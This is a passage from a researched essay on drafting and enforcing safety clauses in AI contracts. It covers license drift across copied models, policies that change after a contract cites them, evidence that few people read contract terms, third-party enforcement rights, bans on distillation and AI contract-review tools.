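Some edits that look like drift are probably deliberate. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) lists 17 harmful changes to standard bond wording that parties had used as leverage in debt negotiations. It examines 100 government bonds from 2020 to 2022 and finds an average of nine such changes in each. A common clause lets the trustee, who acts for the bondholders, correct an obvious error. One altered version lets the government correct the error itself and also make any other change that in its "sole opinion" does no material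 harm to bondholders.

A supplier's lawyer could weaken an incident-reporting clause in the same way by letting the supplier decide which incidents are serious. The change would take a word or two, and a busy customer might not notice it.

A clause library can do more than a law firm to preserve a clause's meaning. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, notes that trade associations and form sellers are more likely than law firms to be nonprofits and to supply industry-standard wording. These providers could publish a short explanation with each clause, stating the problem it addresses and giving examples of events it covers. Courts could then consult the explanation, and lawyers would have a reason not to change the wording.

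### What happens to AI licenses as people copy models

Drift in AI licenses is easy to measure because the website Hugging Face often records which model a developer started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a "parent" model and a modified version of it, from a collection of 1.86 million models. The license had changed in 15% of those links. If that rate applied independently at every step, 44% of models would still have the original license after five generations.

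About 84% of the license changes fit a single ordering, which ran broadly from restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, toward open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache. Documentation also shrank, with a parent model's description about twice as long as that of its modified version.

Changing a model's license label doesn't normally cancel the original terms. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement. A developer who relabels the model as MIT-licensed can't waive Google's restrictions, but the next user may not know they exist.

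*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licenses further, into software that uses the models. It matched popular models to about 136,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a model had a license written specifically for AI, which often restricts how people may use it, the software kept that type of license only 0.4% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary permissive licenses.

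The study reports that 35.5% of the links between models and applications involved a license conflict. This figure depends heavily on the rules used to define a conflict. It falls to 3.2% with rules from the EU's licensing tool and to 1.1% with those from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the other rules omit terms specific to AI, which is plausible, but a figure that can shrink by a factor of thirty is a poor basis for claims about how many people are breaking licenses.

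A follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models, datasets and applications with MIT, Apache and BSD licenses included the license text. These licenses require little of users, mainly that they keep the text and the copyright notice when they pass on a copy. Even so, 95.8% of the models had only a license label, not the full text.

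Complete notices also disappeared. About 28% of models kept the notice from a dataset they were trained on, and about 6% of applications kept the notice from a model they used. If the two steps were independent, fewer than 2% of dataset notices would reach an application. Yet 74% of the applications had complete license documents of their own, so their developers evidently knew how to include them.

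Both studies found applications by searching for code that loads a model by name. Such a program may download the model from Hugging Face instead of including a copy, and it is debatable whether the license terms then have to accompany the program. The results are therefore better evidence that developers seldom pass on license terms than that they are breaking the law.

Business contracts are probably more complete than this, since many of these developers are hobbyists with no counterparty checking their paperwork. Still, missing text would be a bigger problem for a safety clause than for an MIT license. Anyone can look up the terms of the MIT license by name, but a label such as "includes incident reporting" doesn't give the deadline and definitions needed to apply the clause.

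### When a cited document changes

Even without copying, a contract can drift if it cites a document that one party controls. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a November statement against the company cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Suppose that in 2025 a hospital had persuaded Anthropic to promise in a contract that it would follow its published safety policy, including those commitments. What Anthropic owed the hospital after February would depend on a few words:

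- If the contract cited the policy "as amended from time to time," the promise to pause would be gone.
- If it cited the policy "as published on the date of this agreement," the promise would remain, unless the old policy itself allowed Anthropic to change it.
- If it cited only "the policy," the parties could argue about it. A court would probably start with the version that existed when they signed, but it might decide that they had expected updates.

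The old promise might not help the hospital much. A court would be reluctant to order a company to stop developing a model because of one customer's contract, and the hospital would struggle to show that it had lost money because Anthropic didn't pause. The hospital might at least be able to end the contract early.

A source document can also change after a clause is copied from it. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, such as honesty and care, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

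This may well produce better behavior, but it would make a contract harder to enforce. If a customer's contract required a model to follow the Model Spec, the customer could check an answer against a specific rule, but would find it much harder to prove that an answer showed too little care.

Citing the old version would also cause trouble, because OpenAI will presumably train new models to follow the new document. A customer whose contract cites the old version might then have to choose between an outdated model and one that doesn't match the contract.

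### Freezing a clause or keeping it current

The EU's standard contractual clauses for data transfers allow about as little editing as a template can. Companies use them to send personal data to countries whose privacy laws the EU hasn't recognized as adequate. Under the 2021 version, the parties choose the module that fits their situation and fill in an appendix. They can add other terms that don't contradict the clauses, but they can't change the clauses themselves.

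Companies accept this because the unaltered clauses give them a legal basis for the transfer, while rewritten clauses need a regulator's approval. The people whose data is involved can also enforce many of the clauses directly, unlike the rental applicant who has no rights under a developer's API terms. An AI reporting clause could work similarly if a law treated the unaltered clause as proof that a supplier had met some duty. Without such a benefit, a ban on edits would just encourage suppliers to use another form.

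Fixed text also goes out of date. The EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, but for the next three years companies had to rely on transfer clauses from 2010 or earlier. When the European Commission replaced the clauses in June 2021, it gave companies until December 2022 to move their existing contracts to the new text. The switch required a lot of paperwork, even though hardly any companies had to negotiate the wording.

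A dated version is a simpler way to freeze a text. "Apache-2.0" refers to one license, and a later Apache license wouldn't change which license that name refers to. But improvements don't reach old contracts, as with the government bonds that still lack the newer voting clauses years after the market adopted them.

ISDA can update many contracts at once through what it calls a protocol. It publishes an amendment, and each firm that wants it signs a short letter. The amendment then applies to every covered contract between any two firms that have signed. In 2020, ISDA used a protocol to prepare existing contracts for the end of Libor, an interest rate that a huge number of them relied on, and thousands of firms signed up.

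If 100 firms all have contracts with one another, amending the contracts one pair at a time would take 4,950 negotiations, while a protocol takes 100 letters. But the protocol amends a contract only if both firms sign, so if 60 of the firms sign, it reaches only 1,770 pairs, or 36%.

The calculation is different for AI because most contracts are between a few developers and their many customers. If every developer and 60% of customers signed a protocol, it would cover about 60% of the contracts. But one large developer could keep all of its contracts out by refusing to sign. The Libor protocol solved a problem shared by firms on both sides of a contract, and regulators were pressing them to fix it. A developer has no such reason to sign an amendment that only adds to its duties.

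Another option is to let a clause change in only one direction. The contract could adopt each new version of a safety policy automatically unless it gave the customer less protection, in which case the old version would continue to apply. The choices compare as follows:

| What the contract adopts | If the source gets stronger | If the source gets weaker |
|---|---|---|
| The current version | The customer gains protection | The customer loses protection |
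| A dated version | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| A dated version that a protocol can amend | The customer gains if both sides sign | The customer loses only if both sides sign |
| New versions that don't reduce protection | The customer gains protection | The old version continues to apply |

The last row seems to favor the customer most, but it works only if the parties can tell whether a change makes the policy stronger or weaker. That is easy when a reporting deadline goes from 72 hours to 24, but much harder when OpenAI replaces detailed guidance with broad values, since OpenAI could sincerely consider this an improvement and a customer could consider it a loss. A contract could avoid some of these disputes by including the measurable duties, such as deadlines and the list of reportable events, in its own text and citing the developer's policy only for the rest.

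## Whether an unread clause changes conduct

Drafters can copy a safety clause word for word into thousands of contracts, but the people it binds may never read it. Whether it changes what they do depends partly on how many read it and partly on what happens when someone eventually does.

### How often buyers open the terms

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that buyers can get good contract terms even if most of them never read the contract. Under their informed minority hypothesis, if enough buyers compare terms and walk away from bad ones, a seller that can't tell readers from nonreaders has to offer everybody good terms. A US appeals court used similar reasoning in 1996 when it enforced a license that came inside a box of software, on the grounds that competition among sellers protects buyers.

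In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tested the hypothesis by counting how many shoppers read software licenses. They used the browsing records of 45,091 households that had agreed to install tracking software, covering visits to the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. They left out companies that made buyers agree to the license at checkout, so opening it was always the shopper's choice. They counted a shopper as a reader if the license page stayed open for at least one second.

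For the 56 companies that sold software rather than giving it away, the results were as follows:

| Type of visit | Visits | Visits in which the shopper opened the license | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Checkout started | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

The highest figure, 0.17%, came from combining each person's visits over the month. Six of the 3,534 shoppers who started a checkout had opened the license. The median reader in the first row of the table spent 29 seconds on a license, although the average license would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers weren't learning about the terms elsewhere either. On 25 popular review and news sites, people opened a page about license terms in only three of 148,552 sessions. The published version of the study, by Bakos and colleagues, covered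 90 companies and again found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

Far too few buyers read licenses for the hypothesis to work. Bakos and colleagues estimated that good terms would cost a seller about 20% of the price, based on what software companies charged for a year of support. Suppose 1,000 people want a $100 program that costs nothing to copy. A seller with good terms keeps $80 per sale, or $80,000 in all. A seller with bad terms keeps $100 per sale but loses the buyers who read the license. Bad terms earn more if fewer than 200 people read it.

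These data are almost twenty years old, and most of the products were cheap. Sellers might also offer decent terms to protect their reputations, which the study didn't test. But making the terms easier to find probably wouldn't have helped. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. The few who read it were equally likely to buy whether the terms were fair or one-sided.

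Businesses have more reason to read a contract than someone buying a $64 program, but the evidence about them is indirect. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 15% of businesses had reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Among large businesses 48% had done so, and among the smallest 12%. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had a process for managing its security risks. A company that has never considered a risk probably hasn't studied the contract clause about it, though reviewing a supplier's security isn't the same as reading its contract.

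Logan Mine of the research firm Researchscape reports that in a 2026 survey for the legal services company Rocket Lawyer, nearly one in four US business owners said they sign contracts exactly as presented. Some of them may read the contracts and find nothing to change. Lawyers at the London firm Kingsley Napley (2026) write that when staff at growing businesses start using AI tools, usually nobody has read the terms. They give no figures, and their firm sells advice on such contracts.

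Large customers are the most likely to read an AI developer's terms, and they account for a disproportionate share of revenue. One bank may matter more to a developer than a thousand hobbyists. However, this informed minority protects other customers only if the seller can't tell who reads the terms and who doesn't. A developer knows which customers have lawyers and large budgets, and can offer them better terms in a signed order form without changing its public terms.

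### What happens when people read the contract late

People who sign a contract without reading it may consult it when something goes wrong. In a survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had experienced a problem with their rental said it led them to look at the lease. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports three experiments on how the lease then affects tenants' decisions.

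In the first, 397 Massachusetts residents signed a lease for an imaginary apartment. A third of the leases had a clause accepting the landlord's liability for negligence, a third had one denying it, and a third didn't mention it. The leases were otherwise identical. Participants then imagined that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair. Massachusetts law makes the landlord pay in this situation, whatever the lease says.

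In the second experiment, 105 people could search the web and earn an extra $2 for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay. In the third, some of the 405 participants were told what the law was.

| | Lease accepts liability | Lease doesn't mention it | Lease denies liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: would pay for the repair themselves | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| First: would contact the landlord | 71% | 48% | 42% |
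| Second: thought the landlord had to pay | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Second: searched the web | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Third: would pay themselves, not told the law | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Third: would pay themselves, told the law | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The clause denying liability had no legal force, but many people believed it, and it made them less likely to check. Nearly half of those who read it and searched the web still got the answer wrong. A short, clear statement of the law worked much better than a search and cut the share who would pay from 22% to 5%.

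Because Furth-Matzkin assigned the leases at random, the wording caused the different answers. But the answers concerned an imaginary television, and people who have actually lost $200 may try harder. Fewer than half of the participants in the first experiment were renting at the time.

The column for leases that accept liability is the most encouraging for safety clauses. The landlord's duty was the same in all three groups, yet writing it into the lease cut the share of people who would pay from 16% to 2%, a bigger change than the false clause produced in the other direction. So a clause that repeats a legal duty may still be useful. A hospital whose contract says that the supplier must report serious failures is more likely to ask about one, even if a statute already requires the report. It also makes sense that the Philadelphia lawyer with the popular lease preferred not to mention tenants'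 remedies.

Business customers may make the same mistake. ITPro's *Cloud contracts need more flexibility* reports that researchers at Queen Mary College in London interviewed cloud computing companies and their customers, and found that many standard terms were potentially invalid or unenforceable in some countries. The European Commission has noted that few reported cases involve disputes over cloud contracts. A customer who reads that a service comes "as is" may drop a claim that a court would have allowed.

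### Stricter settlements and fewer recorded breaches

Furth-Matzkin's experiments suggest that harsh wording hurts tenants, but Philadelphia's court records seem at first to suggest the opposite. Papamichalis and Ruane compared their strictness score, which counts five types of clause, with what happened after the settlement. Each additional point went with:

- 8.8 percentage points fewer recorded breaches
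- 1.5 points fewer served writs, the orders that let officers remove a tenant
- 1.8 points fewer new eviction filings at the same address within a year
- 0.6 points more cases with no record that the tenant had satisfied the judgment

Attorneys may have used the strict forms for tenants who were less likely to break an agreement anyway, so we can't conclude that the risk of losing their homes made tenants try harder to keep their promises.

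A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 tenants owe a little and 100 owe a lot, and that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second will break any agreement they sign. If attorneys give the strict form to 80 tenants with small debts and 20 with large ones, and the lenient form to the rest, tenants will break 16 of the 100 strict agreements (8 + 8) and 34 of the 100 lenient ones (2 + 32). The strict form appears to prevent more than half of the breaches, although it has no effect.

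The score makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the clauses it counts may prevent breaches without being harsh. For example, a tenant can keep to an affordable payment plan, and a tenant who has already found another apartment will keep a promise to move out.

The records also omit some of the harm that Furth-Matzkin measured. A tenant who gives up a good claim and pays the full debt has breached nothing and faces no writ, so the case looks like a success in the data. A court could learn more by introducing a new form on different dates in different courtrooms and comparing what happened to the tenants.

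### What a safety clause needs to have an effect

Boston's landlords had everything they needed to enforce their settlements. A safety clause, too, needs someone who can observe a breach, a reason for that person to complain, legal standing (the right to ask a court to enforce the promise) and a useful remedy. One can write this roughly as

> expected cost of a breach = *o* × *c* × *s* × *R*

where *o* is the chance that someone outside the company observes the breach, *c* the chance that this person complains, *s* the chance that the complaint succeeds, and *R* what the company then loses.

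The tenant-screening company pays its AI developer $40,000 a year and could recover at most one year's fees if the developer broke a promise to report failures. If *o* is 30%, *c* is 50% and *s* is 80%, a breach costs the developer an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $40,000, or $4,800. The developer saves money by breaking the promise if keeping it costs more than that per customer. Raising the damages tenfold would raise the average cost of a breach to $48,000, but if nobody outside the developer can ever see a breach, that cost is zero however large the damages are.

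Companies keep promises because they fear lawsuits and because they want to keep their customers. An engineer who asks for money to build a reporting system also has a better case if a contract requires one. All of these reasons are weaker when nobody can see a breach.

The clauses discussed so far compare as follows:

| Clause | Who can see a breach | Who wants to complain | Who can enforce it | Likely remedy |
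|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's promises in a Boston settlement | Often the landlord | The landlord | The landlord | Eviction |
| Human review of rankings, under Anthropic's policy | The landlord using the software | The rental applicant | Anthropic | Suspending the software company |
| Developer's promise to report failures to a customer | Mainly the developer | The customer | The customer | Limited damages, or ending the contract |
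| Developer's promise to warn outsiders | Mainly the developer | The outsider | Usually only the customer | Unclear, since the customer may have lost nothing |

In Boston, the landlord has the information, the motive and the legal right to enforce a clause. For the AI clauses, different people have each of these, so a breach may go unpunished even if the wording is perfect.

### Third-party rights and audits

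Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. US courts make an exception for an intended beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to give an enforceable right. They don't extend it to outsiders who would merely benefit if the parties kept their promises. Under a 1999 statute in England, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit them and nothing shows that the parties intended otherwise. Business contracts routinely include a sentence excluding such rights.

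An American case shows how little outsiders can expect from a protective clause that doesn't require enforcement. Walmart's contracts with its foreign suppliers included a code of conduct on pay and working conditions, and let Walmart inspect the factories. Workers from several countries sued Walmart for failing to monitor the suppliers. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled against them because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect but hadn't promised anyone that it would.

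In *Astra v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed the federal government's standard agreement limiting what they could charge certain clinics. A California county that ran such clinics sued over alleged overcharging. The US Supreme Court held that the county couldn't sue, because the agreement only repeated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to enforce them. An AI clause copied from a reporting statute could likewise fail to give an outsider any right to a report, though it might still remind a customer to ask for one, as the honest lease clause did for tenants.

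A drafter can avoid this by naming the people who may enforce the clause. For example, a contract could let people demand an account of what happened if a model entered their computer systems without permission. The EU's data-transfer clauses already give outsiders rights of this kind. A developer would reasonably worry about thousands of lawsuits, so the clause might entitle outsiders to information but not to damages. The contract could also appoint one body to enforce the promise for everyone it protects, as a trustee does for bondholders.

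Audit rights help customers detect a breach by letting them, or an auditor acting for them, inspect the developer's records. But a right to audit has no effect until somebody pays to use it. If 500 small customers can audit the same developer, each would prefer that another customer pay. A better clause would require one independent audit every year, with the results sent to every customer. OpenAI's agreement already has a somewhat similar arrangement for security, under which customers can ask for the company's latest audit report.

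Even a good audit helps outsiders only if the auditor reports to someone who can act on the findings. The Walmart workers, for example, would have gained little from an inspector who reported only to Walmart.

### The ban on training competing models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to do this in order to build competing models. The blog post *distilling the arguments down* quotes OpenAI's terms, which bar customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI." This should be among the most effective restrictions in either company's terms, because the developer wrote it, profits from it, has the right to enforce it, and keeps records of what customers send to its models.

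It has still not stopped large-scale distillation, if the accusations are correct. Early in 2026, Anthropic said it had found three "industrial-scale campaigns" by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to extract Claude's abilities (Jenkins, *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, 2026). The White House issued a memorandum on the subject in April. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

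In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the companies broke terms they had accepted. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

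Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a breach. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to write some training data for a small model that does one job, such as converting PDFs to text. The small model then produces a much larger dataset, and the developer uses it to train a new model. It isn't obvious that the final model is a distilled copy of GPT, and OpenAI would see only the first step in its records.

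The law is also unsettled. Copyright doesn't help the developers much, because distillation copies a model's behavior and not its code or weights. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* therefore calls contract law "the real battleground." Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that the developers would win under contract law either. They found many violations of AI terms, but no developer that had sought damages or a court order rather than just suspending accounts. They think a court might refuse to let a contract create something close to a copyright in material that copyright law leaves free, and that bans on competition are especially vulnerable.

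*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view, that a company loses its usual freedom to study a rival's product if it knowingly breaks a term it accepted. The paper relies partly on the 1996 boxed-software case, in which the court enforced a limit on using data that copyright didn't protect. The case is a real precedent, but the court's faith in competition looks less convincing now that research has shown how few people read licenses.

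Even a clear legal victory might not be worth much, because a US judgment would be hard to collect from a company whose assets are in China. Closing the company's accounts is quicker, but a determined company can open others under different names.

The ban may still have some effect. An American company with money in American banks may well obey it, and without the ban there might be far more distillation. The ban also gives developers a clear reason to close an account. But it may most affect the people developers worry about least. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictions like this one discourage good-faith research. A university lawyer who reads the terms may tell a professor not to train a model on Claude's answers, while a well-funded rival goes ahead. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those by statute.

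### Whether AI contract review solves the reading problem

AI tools can now read a contract in seconds, so the time it takes no longer needs to stop anyone from reading one. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, 95% of organizations that didn't yet use AI to manage their agreements were planning or considering it. Deloitte sells services in this area, and considering a tool doesn't mean adopting it, but the trend is clearly toward wider use.

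Tests from 2025 suggest that the tools were already good at finding terms but less good at deciding what to do about them. In February, the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI products with lawyers. The best products beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents, but the lawyers did better at redlining (marking up a contract with proposed changes). In August, Liu, Li and colleagues tested 19 language models in *ContractEval* and found that open-weight models were more likely than the others to wrongly report that a contract had no relevant clause. Today's models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what current tools can do.

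Finding a clause is also easier than noticing that a useful one is missing. *ContractEval* used contracts that lawyers had labeled for 41 kinds of information, mostly types of clause. The labels cover audit rights and third-party beneficiaries but not AI incidents, so a model could get a perfect score without detecting that a supplier had not promised to report failures.

A tool can detect a missing clause only by comparing the contract with something else, such as other companies' contracts. City AM's *New Study from Icertis and World Commerce & Contracting Dispels AI Disillusionment Myth* reports a survey in which 74% of respondents named contract benchmarking as a priority for AI. (Icertis sells contract software.) Suppose a tool treats a clause as standard if it appears in more than half of similar contracts, and an incident-reporting clause appears in 3% of them. The tool won't flag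 its absence from the other 97%. When the clause does appear, the tool may mark it as unusual, which gives the supplier's lawyer a reason to ask for its removal. Once more than half of the contracts had the clause, the same tool would flag any contract that lacked it.

The alternative is to compare the contract with the company's playbook, a list of terms that it wants or refuses. If a hospital's playbook requires 72 hours' notice of serious AI failures, the tool can flag every supplier's contract that lacks it, without anyone at the hospital having to remember to check. Clause libraries could help by publishing their clauses in a form that companies can load into these tools. The hospital still needs a supplier that will negotiate, which most API customers don't have.

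AI review may be more useful after something has gone wrong. Tenants in Furth-Matzkin's third experiment mostly stopped giving up their rights once they had a short, accurate explanation of the law. A customer whose AI system has failed could give the contract to a review tool and ask what the supplier owes. The tool would have to account for the law as well as the contract, because an accurate summary of an unenforceable clause would mislead the customer as much as the clause does.
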